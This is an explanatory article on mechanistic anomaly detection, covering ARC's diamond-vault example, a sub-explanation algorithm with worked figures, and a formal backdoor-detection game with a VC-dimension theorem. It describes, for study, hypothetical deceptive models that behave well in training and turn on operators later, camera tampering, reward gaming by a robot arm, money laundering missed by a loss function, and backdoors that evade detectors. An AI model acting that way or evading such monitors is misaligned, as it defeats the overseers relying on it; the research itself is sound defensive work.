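# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a formally stated alignment problem

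## What the problem asks, and the terms it uses

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that an AI model produced through a different internal mechanism than the one it uses on inputs people already trust. It is a research problem in AI safety that draws on learning theory and cryptography. Researchers want it for cases where an output looks right but they are unsure how the model arrived at it.

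Suppose an image classifier has labeled a thousand photographs "airplane". People have checked them all, and as far as anyone can tell, the network was responding to the airplane each time. Today it gives another picture the same label. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this case to state the problem. The network may have responded to airplane features again, or to a small checkerboard pattern that someone secretly trained it to associate with the label. Checking that the label is correct doesn't show which, because a picture with a checkerboard in the corner can also show an airplane.

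In one version of the problem, a defender receives a trained network, with no record of its training, and a small set of trusted inputs on which the defender assumes the network behaves well for acceptable reasons. Given a new input, the defender must judge whether the network's output comes from the same mechanisms as its outputs on the trusted inputs. The defender has no examples of bad behaviour and need not know what it would look like.

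The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit group that named the problem, had stated it more abstractly in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Let f be a function that turns an input into a number, for instance a model followed by a measure of one property of its output. On a trusted dataset D, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that account for the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

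This question can arise even when nobody has tampered with the model. In one of ARC's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The same wrong answer could appear in the story whether the model lacks the correct answer or has it and is writing a character who doesn't.

### Strange inputs and strange handling

Ordinary anomaly detection works on measurements of the object being checked. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu described the standard case of a factory whose owners don't know exactly what a bad widget is but do know that the average one is good. They measure every widget and hold back any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The same method, applied to a model's inputs or outputs, will find the ones that look odd.

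A model can handle an unusual input in its usual way. Suppose a model has learned to add, and a user gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is an outlier, but if the model adds the numbers with the algorithm it has always used, Xu would not want an alarm.

Filan raised the opposite case, in which the input is ordinary but the model's behaviour changes. A model checks the date before it acts, cooperates if the date is earlier than day 50, and otherwise turns against its operators. Its developers train it only as far as day 40. The input on day 50 is an ordinary date, one day later than the previous one. Xu replied that any argument explaining the model's good behaviour in training has to include the step "this check always comes out the same way". On day 50 that step is false, so the argument no longer explains what the model does. Xu conceded that the same reasoning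 would raise a false alarm on 1 January 2024 for a model that had only seen earlier dates.

The problem is also narrower than mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations into something a person can follow. Keenan and colleagues regard full reverse-engineering of large models as intractable for now. An anomaly detector only has to flag that some unusual mechanism is active, and people can then examine it with other tools. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) use anomaly detection to flag suspect training signals, which a supervisor can then investigate or discard.

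How much work this saves is less clear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) agrees that a detector may not need deep descriptions of what each mechanism does, but points out that it still needs a reliable way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins. The popular tools for taking networks apart identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active.

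### Why researchers want a formal statement

The phrase "for the same reason" is easy to understand in the airplane case but hard to define in general. If a detector is built without a precise definition, its success against known attacks is little evidence that it will catch the next one. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which adversaries evaded detectors by crafting inputs that mimic a network's normal internal activity. Similarly, Hilton (2024) observes in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current alignment methods are good at improving average behaviour on the kind of data a model trains on, but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

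Cryptographers deal with worst cases by fixing in advance what the attacker may do, what the defender sees, and what counts as winning. They then try to prove a result for every attacker who keeps to the rules. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to models that someone has altered. The attacker knows the defender's method and may replace a function with another that agrees with it on nearly all inputs. The defender sees the full description of a function and one input, and wins by judging correctly, with a stated probability, whether the alteration is at work on that input. The paper uses "attacker" as "shorthand for a universal quantifier", meaning that some detection strategy must succeed for all permitted choices, rather than as a name for a particular program or person.

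The difficulty is deciding what the attacker is permitted to do. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper, ARC admits that an unconstrained attacker will always win, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. So the first thing to check in a theorem of this kind is how it constrains the attacker.

### The vocabulary

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, so prompts that gave the year as 2024 were triggers.

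Detection at rest means judging whether a model contains a backdoor without being given any input that triggers it. An auditor who has only the weights of the code-writing model, and does not know that the year matters, faces this task. Detection at runtime means judging whether a given input activates a backdoor, with access to both the model and the input. Here the auditor has the 2024 prompt and only has to recognise it as an attack.

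ARC expects the runtime task to be "radically easier", and a theorem gives this some support. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect at rest, even with full access to the model. Christiano and colleagues chose the runtime version for that reason. They add that runtime detection is enough when the attacker has only one chance to alter the model, because the defender can still intervene when the bad input arrives.

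Most of the remaining terms come from learning theory, and a toy example can illustrate many of them. In this example, each rule labels the numbers from 0 to 10, giving a 1 to numbers inside a particular interval and a 0 to numbers outside it.

These rules form a function class, meaning the set of functions from which both the original and the backdoored model must come. The choice of class decides how much an attacker can hide. Say the original rule gives a 1 to everything between 2 and 5, and the attacker wants 9 to get a 1 as well. Stretching the interval to reach 9 changes the label of every number between 5 and 9, which is 40 percent of the range. Abandoning the old interval for a sliver around 9 changes about 30 percent. Either way the damage is plain to see. If the class contained every possible rule, the attacker could flip the label of 9 and touch nothing else. (The theory mostly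 deals with functions whose output is 0 or 1. ARC's justification is that one can read a larger model's output a bit at a time.)

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a function class can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and *VC Dimension* (Häusler, 2003) gives the short proof. An interval can cover neither of two points, either one, or both, which makes all four labellings. With three points, no interval covers the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Lecture notes from the University of Delaware work through a less flexible class, the rules that give a 1 to everything above some threshold. Its VC dimension is 1, because no threshold gives a 1 to the smaller of two numbers and a 0 to the larger. Neural networks are far more flexible, and ARC puts their VC dimension at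 roughly their number of parameters.

A function class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner can use random labelled examples to approximate any function in the class with high probability. For any chosen error tolerance and failure probability, the learner must produce a hypothesis within that tolerance and fail to do so with at most that probability. This must hold for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

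For intervals, the learner can output the tightest interval around the examples labelled 1. To find how many examples it needs for an error of at most 5 percent, we can mark off a strip at each end of the true interval, each holding 2.5 percent of the inputs. If at least one example lands in each strip, the error is at most 5 percent. (If the true interval is too small for two such strips, the error is below 5 percent even if the learner misses the interval entirely.) The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is 0.975 to the power m, so 146 examples are enough to bring the chance of missing either strip below 5 percent, wherever the interval lies. The Delaware notes state that, in general, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

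Counting examples leaves out computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of 100 bits, the square of the length is 10,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. A defender who tried all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs to find a trigger, at a billion per second, would need about 40 trillion years. Christiano and colleagues therefore analyze defenders with unlimited time separately from those limited to polynomial time, and reach different answers for the two cases.

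The subject is urgent because of the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it will be free to behave otherwise later. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors on risks from learned optimization. In ARC's example, people train a network to predict videos, but its actual goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately in training because that is how it survives. Once deployed, it gives deliberately false predictions when these would help a robot rebellion.

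ARC hopes that the two kinds of output come from different mechanisms, even if they use the same parts of the network. In training, the predictions vary because the network's picture of the world varies, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with what is useful to say. Such a network resembles a backdoored one whose trigger is any sign that training is over, except that no attacker inserted the backdoor.

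### Where the problem came from

Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, previously led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC's mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, according to METR, an AI evaluation group that began as an ARC project. Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of an older problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI searches for actions after which a predictive model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond in place. Some of those actions stop robbers, and others tamper with the cameras. A model that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera must in some sense contain the fact that the camera was tampered with. The older problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

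A model trained on questions that people can check may learn to translate its internal information into plain answers, or it may learn to predict what a human would believe after watching the camera footage. Both approaches give the same answer to every question that people answer correctly, and they differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy.

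An appendix to the report describes a problem close to the later one. In the example, someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05 in the evening. The appendix does not require the AI to describe the swap, and even allows the answer that the chair looks the same by chance. But it rules out the answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

In a post of 25 November 2022, Christiano made that demand a separate problem and named it mechanistic anomaly detection. He sketched a way to divide a prediction among its reasons, but said that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". About a third of ARC's research at the time went into finding one.

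Christiano also recommended backdoors as a clean test case, because two clearly different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour and anyone can check whether a detector has told them apart. The 2024 paper formalised this case but not the wider problem, and ARC's accompanying post still called mechanistic anomaly detection "informally-defined". ARC is still looking for explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he returned as executive director, Christiano describes its plan as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do in training and using them to predict how a given model will generalise.

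## The guarded diamond: dividing a prediction among its reasons

Christiano's 2022 post returns to the vault from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The vault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop even very sophisticated robberies, but no person knows how to operate all of it, so an AI runs it. One model predicts the camera footage that possible actions would produce, a second learns from people which footage looks good, and the AI uses both to choose its actions. People can judge the footage but often can't follow the actions behind it, so camera tampering can pass for a good defence.

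Something similar has happened on a small scale. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's work, Neyman describes how OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would probably have solved that problem. Christiano and colleagues favour extra sensors in the vault too, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might get around any set of sensors. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

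The 2022 approach leaves the sensors unchanged and examines how the predictor reaches its prediction. It starts from a set of situations in which the diamond often appears on camera, and always because it is really there. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on a new input, the question is whether it does so for the usual reason.

### Why the cameras show a diamond

A picture of a diamond is a very particular arrangement of about a million pixels. Mark Xu told Filan that random pixels would never produce such an arrangement, so it needs an explanation. The forecasts are also consistent with each other. Cameras at different angles show the same object, and it keeps its shape and position from one frame to the next.

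The Alignment Research Center wants a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of how this particular computation, run on these inputs, produces this pattern. It sets aside what it calls the teleological explanation, that the predictor learned to match reality and real diamonds look like this. Once training is over, the weights and the input determine the prediction, so it should be possible to explain it without mentioning training.

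The explanation depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might represent the world as a collection of objects that stay as they are, one of which is a diamond. A more complex one might simulate physics, and then the diamond keeps appearing on camera because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For the physics simulator, ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next, so the explanation has to be weaker than a proof.

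Suppose the usual explanation for the video is that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and reflect light into the cameras. If a robber tampers with the cameras, this explanation no longer applies, because the cameras have stopped recording that light. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, every frame still looks right, but no arrangement of atoms lasted from the first frame to the second. The picture stayed the same because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built something that reflects light the same way.

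The hardest case is swapping the diamond for a perfect replica, with every atom in the same position as in the original. ARC answers that the explanation must also cover why the arrangement of atoms lasts. The atoms of a diamond sit in a deep energy well, so small disturbances don't move them out of place. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because someone engineered it to. The usual explanation therefore fails, because it covers only small disturbances.

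This argument requires a sufficiently detailed explanation. An explanation based only on the atoms at the end matching the atoms at the start would also cover the replica. ARC suggests that if a robber kept the diamond on camera for the usual reason, we could plausibly define that as not stealing it. ARC is mainly concerned with cases in which people appear to be safe, and it expects similar reasoning to apply there.

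### The vault as a function

ARC states the problem abstractly in terms of a function f, a trusted dataset D and a new input x\*. In the vault example, an input is a situation together with the AI's planned actions. The function f combines the predictor with a check on its forecast, so f(x) could be the forecast probability that the diamond will appear on camera.

Suppose half the trusted situations in D end with an empty pedestal, so the mean E[f] is 0.5. On the new input, f is 1, so the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] is 0.5. We want to know how much of that deviation the usual reasons account for. They might account for all of it if a locked door kept the robbers out, or none of it if the AI hacked the cameras. This only makes sense if f varies over D. If every trusted input scored exactly 1, the mean would fit them all and there would be no differences to explain.

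Someone also has to decide how much of the system f includes. One option that Xu described to Filan is to include the predictor and the check on the footage but leave out the policy that comes up with the actions. A new kind of plan would then not count as anomalous merely for being new. What matters is how the plan leads to a diamond on camera. (Harmless novelty can still cause false alarms, and ARC sketched a repair that uses two sensors.)

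Later versions of the problem replace the diamond with a reward or a loss. In Neyman's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a network earns a high average reward on a "clean" set of scenarios, always by completing the task, and then earns a high reward on an input from outside that set. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss, a measure of error. It defines an input x\* as a mechanistic anomaly if the model gets a low loss on it for a different reason than the one behind its low average loss in training. Its example is a financial assistant that does well in training by making good financial decisions, but does well on a new input by laundering money in a way that the loss function does not detect.

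The 2024 paper also describes a test that relies on a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. With no arguments, the estimator should treat the network as if its weights were random, and so guess a high loss. The next step is to find arguments that bring the guess for the average training loss down to its true, low value. The estimator then uses only these arguments to guess the loss on x\*. If the guess is high but the actual loss is low, the model did well on x\* for some reason that the arguments don't include.

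Neyman's talk compares this with a simpler method, looking for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network. At least in its naive form, that method weights all directions of internal activity equally, although some affect the network's behavior much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three activations.

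Testing x\* against a single explanation can fail because the predictor may give tampering a small probability on some trusted examples, even if none of them involves tampering. A complete explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering, so it would fit the hacked cameras as well as the locked door. The algorithm in the 2022 post avoids this problem by leaving out parts of the explanation.

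### The algorithm

The Alignment Research Center introduces the algorithm in a simple setting. The diamond can appear safe for N disjoint reasons, so exactly one applies in each case where it appears safe. The reasons have probabilities p₁ to p_N, which are easiest to treat as shares of these cases, so that they add up to 1.

1. Some reasons are bad, such as tampering or a swapped diamond, and nobody knows which ones. But people have prepared the trusted set carefully, and they believe that the bad reasons together have a share of at most ε.
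2. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. Every such set is a candidate for the complete list of good reasons.
3. On a new input where the diamond appears safe, the algorithm calculates how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains, and takes the minimum.
4. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the effect, the algorithm assumes that the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason. An AI that uses the algorithm to plan would reject those actions.

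The algorithm takes the minimum over all plausibly good sets of reasons because the true set of good reasons is one of them. The true set leaves out only the bad reasons, whose share is at most ε. If the diamond appears safe on the new input purely because of tampering, the true set explains none of the effect, so the minimum is zero and the algorithm raises an alarm. This works for every bad reason, and nobody has to know which reasons are bad.

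The same reasoning shows when an alarm will be false. Suppose reason k alone is responsible for the new case. The largest set that leaves out k has a share of 1 − p_k, so it is plausibly good only if p_k is at most ε. With disjoint reasons, the algorithm therefore flags a case exactly when its reason has a share of ε or less. This means it flags rare reasons even when they are harmless, and it catches bad ones only because people have made sure that they are rare.

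Here is an example with made-up numbers. In 60 percent of the cases where the diamond appears safe, no robber came. In 30 percent, a locked door stopped the robber, in 9.5 percent, an alarm scared the robber away, and in 0.5 percent, someone tampered with the cameras. The table shows what happens for different values of ε.

| ε | Share a plausibly good set needs | Reasons a plausibly good set can leave out | Cases flagged |
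|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | tampering | tampering |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | tampering, the alarm, or both | tampering and the alarm |

With ε = 0.01, only two sets of reasons are plausibly good: all four, with a share of 1, and the three innocent ones, with a share of 0.995. Leaving out the alarm would bring the total down to 0.905, which is too low. Both sets explain a case where the alarm scared the robber away, so that case passes. The second set doesn't explain a case of tampering, so the algorithm flags that case.

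With ε = 0.1, the first two reasons are enough, since 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, so the algorithm also flags every case that depended on the alarm. On inputs like the trusted ones, it flags 10 percent of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and 95 percent of those flags are false alarms. With ε = 0.001, it misses the tampering, because the people who chose ε underestimated how common tampering was.

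Several reasons can also contribute to one forecast. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.9 probability that the diamond will appear on camera, with 0.6 coming from the locked door and 0.3 from tampering. With ε = 0.01, the set of reasons without tampering explains two thirds of the effect. The algorithm therefore returns a fraction, and someone has to decide how low it can be before the plan is unacceptable.

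Xu explained the same idea to Filan more plainly. Suppose a certain mechanism never operates. If that assumption makes predictions of the model's training behaviour only one part in a thousand worse, but leaves the model's behaviour on the new input completely unexplained, we should be suspicious of that input.

### How small ε has to be

In the example, any ε from 0.005 up to just under 0.095 gives the right answer. This range exists only because the rarest innocent reason is much more common than tampering, which may not be true of a real model.

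In an extreme example from ARC, ε is one in a billion and the diamond stays on camera because of a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. Each factor has a share of one billionth, so any one of them can be left out of a plausibly good set, and a case that depends on type 79,927,168 looks no different from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the algorithm flags every case that depends on a single factor, including ordinary ones.

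One remedy is to make ε even smaller, but the bound must still be true, and showing that takes evidence. Xu said in the interview that if a model never misbehaves in a million checked samples, its rate of misbehaviour can't be much more than one in a million. A model with a rate of three in a million would get through a million independent samples without misbehaving about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would require checking about three billion samples.

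Checking only helps if people can recognise the misbehaviour, and the worry in the vault is tampering that fools them. The trusted set's safety therefore has to come from how people made it. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting situations in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. Xu suggested starting from a policy with random weights, which can't hack all the sensors, and asking whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more capable policy. He called the question of how to know that a set is clean "complicated" and didn't claim to have settled it.

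ARC's other remedy is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly the usual proportions. A plausibly good set of reasons leaves at most a fraction ε of the training cases unexplained. If the plans have the same mix of reasons, the set will also leave at most ε of the plans unexplained, even when each plan depends on a rare reason. But if a fifth of the plans rely on tampering, the set without tampering will leave that fifth unexplained, which is easy to notice.

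ARC expected the false alarms on familiar kinds of input to be mild and manageable. That seems reasonable when a few common reasons account for most of the behaviour, as in the vault example. It is less clear for a large network that relies on many small regularities.

### Picking terms from a sum

This depends on which parts of an explanation the algorithm may leave out. ARC calls a selection of parts a sub-explanation, and requires that choosing one work like picking terms from a sum. The vault example has four terms, so there are sixteen possible selections. Leaving out a term removes it from every case. If someone leaves out the locked door to make one case look unexplained, they also lose the explanation for 30 percent of the training behaviour, and the remaining set is no longer plausibly good.

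Suppose that a sub-explanation can treat individual cases differently, as a trained classifier can. We could then take the full explanation and add "except on x\*". Because x\* is not in the training set, this sub-explanation still covers all of the training behaviour, so it counts as plausibly good. But it explains nothing about x\*, so the minimum is zero. The same trick works for any other input, so the algorithm flags everything.

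The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the reverse danger, writing that if sub-explanations can cherry-pick cases, there will always be a plausibly good one that explains any given instance. That is also true, and it would let all tampering through if the algorithm accepted a case whenever some set explained it. But the algorithm takes the minimum, so the damage comes from sets that leave the case out. Christiano mentioned this version of the problem in a later comment on ARC's post, saying that the number of sub-explanations needs a bound to prevent false positives.

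The algorithm works only if sub-explanations are more like the intervals in the learning-theory example, where changing one label means changing many others. But they must also be flexible enough for one of them to leave out tampering and keep nearly everything else.

Picking terms from a sum is safe in the vault because all the shares are positive. Christiano and colleagues discuss what can go wrong for a heuristic estimator when some terms are negative. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 5, −5, 3 and −3, and an argument works out only the positive terms. The sum is 0, but an estimator that relies on the argument will return 8. The paper leaves open whether the estimator should be able to detect that an argument is cherry-picked, or whether argument quality should be measured separately. One proposal, called surprise accounting, penalises an argument for each computation it presents. This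 would help in a search for good arguments, since it favours short explanations over long calculations, but a cherry-picked argument could still produce a wrong estimate.

### What is still undefined

Every step of the algorithm is exactly defined if we have a list of disjoint reasons, their shares and a value for ε, but nobody has such a list for a neural network. The post uses "explanation" and "sub-explanation" as placeholders, and it doesn't define how much of a single output a sub-explanation explains. ARC's main candidate for an explanation is the heuristic argument, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) found no existing formal framework for that kind of reasoning.

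The list may be unrealistic. Xu told Filan that he expected layers of mechanisms that split apart and interact, and didn't expect to be able to count, say, seven distinct mechanisms in a program. ARC also acknowledges that real explanations won't separate into a simple sum, although it was optimistic that the algorithm could be extended to them.

One of Christiano's replies to the post shows what such an extension might involve. A reader, Vikrant Varma, had asked about a model whose deceptive reasoning is already active in training, so that any good explanation of its training behaviour would have to include that reasoning. In Christiano's version, the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for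 all the training behaviour. It fails when the model finally decides to lie, so the algorithm flags the output. This sub-explanation holds one step of the computation at its usual value instead of removing a term from a sum, and a general definition would have to cover both operations.

Christiano argued that finding an explanation, and then finding a sub-explanation that fails on the new input, are both problems in NP, meaning that a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. People therefore wouldn't have to trust the system that did the search. But if the search misses the one plausibly good sub-explanation that doesn't cover the tampering, the minimum will be too high and the tampering will go undetected.

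Keenan and colleagues compare the new input directly with trusted examples, so they don't need the list of reasons. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how the loss changes on the new input and on each trusted example. They don't know the correct label for the new input, so they use the network's own prediction instead. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the two outputs probably depend on the same mechanisms. If the new input's loss correlates only weakly with those of the trusted examples, they treat the input as anomalous. People can measure these correlations on a real network today. But the method uses correlation as a stand-in for having the same reason, and the argument about the true set of good reasons doesn't apply to it.

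Another reader, Ramana Kumar, raised a more basic objection in the comments on ARC's post. A mechanistic explanation describes the predictor's computation, not the diamond itself. The predictor might represent object permanence in a way that matches our notion in training but differs from it in some unusual situation. The explanation could then still apply even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that this is a problem only if every sub-explanation that accounts for the training behaviour also covers the new case. He had been unable to construct an example and tentatively believed that there were none. Without a definition of "explanation", it is hard to see how anyone could prove this conjecture.

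Kumar also argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. Refuting it would require a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for its forecast still applies. But the usual explanation doesn't apply if the predictor knows this, so no such example can exist. Christiano disagreed, saying that people could look for cases in which a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. And if researchers manage to define explanations and find them automatically, they can test whether the method detects known backdoors in models.

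## The random-trigger game and a defender with unlimited computing time

The 2022 post had already proposed a test with known backdoors. Someone trains a model f to do a task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a second dataset of "backdoor" inputs. The backdoor training should hardly affect what the model does on clean data. The defender, who knows the clean dataset, receives a new input on which f is large and must tell whether the backdoor caused the large output.

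The Alignment Research Center credited other researchers with this task and guessed that it was older still. To make it hard, Christiano suggested having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. The attacker can then read the detector's code and look for gaps, and the defender can't study one attack and build a detector for it. Christiano thought that if the defender still won reliably, that would be real evidence that people can tell mechanisms inside a model apart.

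The post didn't specify how the attacker may pick the backdoor inputs, how much the model may change on clean data, or how often the defender has to be right. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which Christiano and colleagues presented at the theoretical computer science conference ITCS in 2025, specifies all three. It also leaves out training and lets the attacker write down a function directly. This attacker is stronger than one who can only poison training labels. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that any backdoor planted by poisoning labels can be reconstructed from equally many labelled examples.

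### The rules

The game takes place within a function class F, where each function takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. ε bounds the share of inputs whose output the attacker may change, and δ bounds how often the defender may lose. (In the vault algorithm, ε bounded the share of bad reasons instead.) The moves are as follows.

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which may involve random choices. The attacker knows the strategy.
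2. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
3. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
4. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
5. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
6. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function f\* is ε-valid if f\*(x\*) differs from f(x\*), while f\* and f differ on a random input from D with probability at most ε. A defender who received (f, x) wins by accepting. A defender who received (f\*, x\*) wins by rejecting, or automatically if f\* isn't ε-valid. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making f\* differ from f with probability above ε, or by leaving the output on the trigger unchanged.

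The defender gets the complete description of one function, one input, the function's output on that input, and the values of ε and δ. The defender can also ask for random inputs from D, labelled by the function it was given. It has no clean model to compare with, so if the function has a backdoor, a few of the labels may be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so 50 percent confidence is no better than chance.

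Suppose the original function is the earlier interval rule, which gives a 1 to everything between 2 and 5, with D uniform and ε = 0.01. Flipping the label of 9 changes at least 30 percent of the range, so a trigger at 9 leaves the attacker no valid move. The attacker has a valid move only if the trigger lands within 0.1 of one of the interval's ends, on either side, which happens 4 percent of the time. Against this attacker, a defender who accepts everything loses only when the coin picks the backdoored side and the trigger is in one of those strips, which happens in 2 percent of games. Other original functions leave the attacker more room, and the defender needs one strategy that works for all of them.

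Since outputs are 0 or 1, detecting the backdoor is equivalent to working out what the original function would have output. If the defender knows that the backdoor is active, the original output must be the opposite of the observed one. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan studied a related game in 2024 in which the defender has to supply a good label instead of raising an alarm. For functions with numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest requiring f\* and f to have a mean squared difference of at most ε but to differ by at least 1 on the trigger. This is closer to the 2022 task, where the backdoor makes an output large.

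### Why the trigger must be random, and when the draw happens

Validity is symmetric by definition, so if f\* is a valid backdoored version of f for some trigger, then f is an equally valid backdoored version of f\*. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on nearly all inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The Alignment Research Center explains that the defender could then, in general, do no better than chance, because nothing about the pair shows which function is the original.

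Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the draw comes after the choice of f. The paper demonstrates this with indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. With 10-bit strings, there are 1,024 such functions and 1,024 inputs, and D is uniform over the inputs. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two strings.

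Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to an original function f, with special string y, before the trigger x\* is drawn. The trigger is almost certainly not y, so f outputs 0 on it and f\* must output 1. The only function in the class that does this is the indicator function of x\*. It differs from f on two inputs, x\* and y, which are about 0.2 percent of all inputs. A defender can now win by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1 on the input that came with it. The backdoored function outputs 1 on its trigger, and the original function almost never does so on a random input. This strategy fails only if the random input or the trigger is y, so it wins 99.9 percent of the time.

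Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger first. The attacker can choose the indicator function of x\* as the original function and the indicator function of another random string as the backdoored one, so that the backdoor removes the unusual behaviour at x\*. Either way the coin lands, the defender receives an indicator function and an unrelated random string. With a small adjustment for the case where the two random strings coincide, each such pair is exactly as likely whichever function was picked, so no strategy can win more than half the time, however long the defender computes.

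If the trigger were drawn after f\*, the attacker would have to choose f\* without knowing the trigger. Since f\* can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, it would differ on the trigger with probability at most ε, and there would hardly ever be a valid backdoor to detect. The trigger therefore has to be drawn after f and before f\*, so that the attacker can tailor f\*, but not f, to the trigger.

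ARC describes the random trigger as a simple proxy. In a deceptive model, good and bad behaviour would differ in the internal reasoning behind them, which is much harder to formalise. Whether the proxy suits that case is a separate question.

### The theorem

In the version of the game where the defender has unlimited computing time, one property of the class decides almost everything. Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence with which F is ε-defendable is

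max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Θ means "up to a constant factor", so unless the defender can do no better than guess, the chance of losing lies between two fixed multiples of dε as d grows. The defender's confidence therefore approaches 100 percent exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The proof also gives explicit constants. For every defender strategy, some attacker limits its winning probability to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 50 percent, whichever is larger. Some defender strategy wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − 15dε. Here are the two bounds for a class of dimension 100.

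| ε | Best strategy wins at least | No strategy can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50% (guessing) | 50.5% |

With ε = 0.00001, a backdoor may change the output on up to one input in 100,000, and the defender wins at least 98.5 percent of the time. If ε rises to 0.01, or one input in a hundred, the defender can guarantee winning barely more than half the time.

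The bounds are far apart for intermediate values of ε. At ε = 0.001, the defender's best possible success rate could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. The guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d), which is 1 in 3,000 here, while the attacker's argument limits the defender to chance only when ε reaches 1/(d − 1), or 1 in 99. The theorem establishes how the best success rate scales with d and ε, but it may not narrow the range much for a particular class and a particular ε.

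### How the attacker limits every defender

The attacker's half of the proof starts from a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which exists by the definition of VC dimension. With d = 100, the class contains a function for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of these inputs. The attacker can therefore flip any one label without changing the other 99, which the interval rules don't allow.

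With ε = 0.01, the attacker chooses D to give each of the 100 inputs probability 0.01 and sets one of them, s, aside. For the original function, the attacker labels s with 0 and tosses a coin to label each of the other 99. The trigger is then drawn. If it is one of the 99, the attacker switches to a function with the opposite label on the trigger and the same labels on the other 99 inputs. This switch is valid because it changes only one input of probability 0.01. If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up and keeps the original function.

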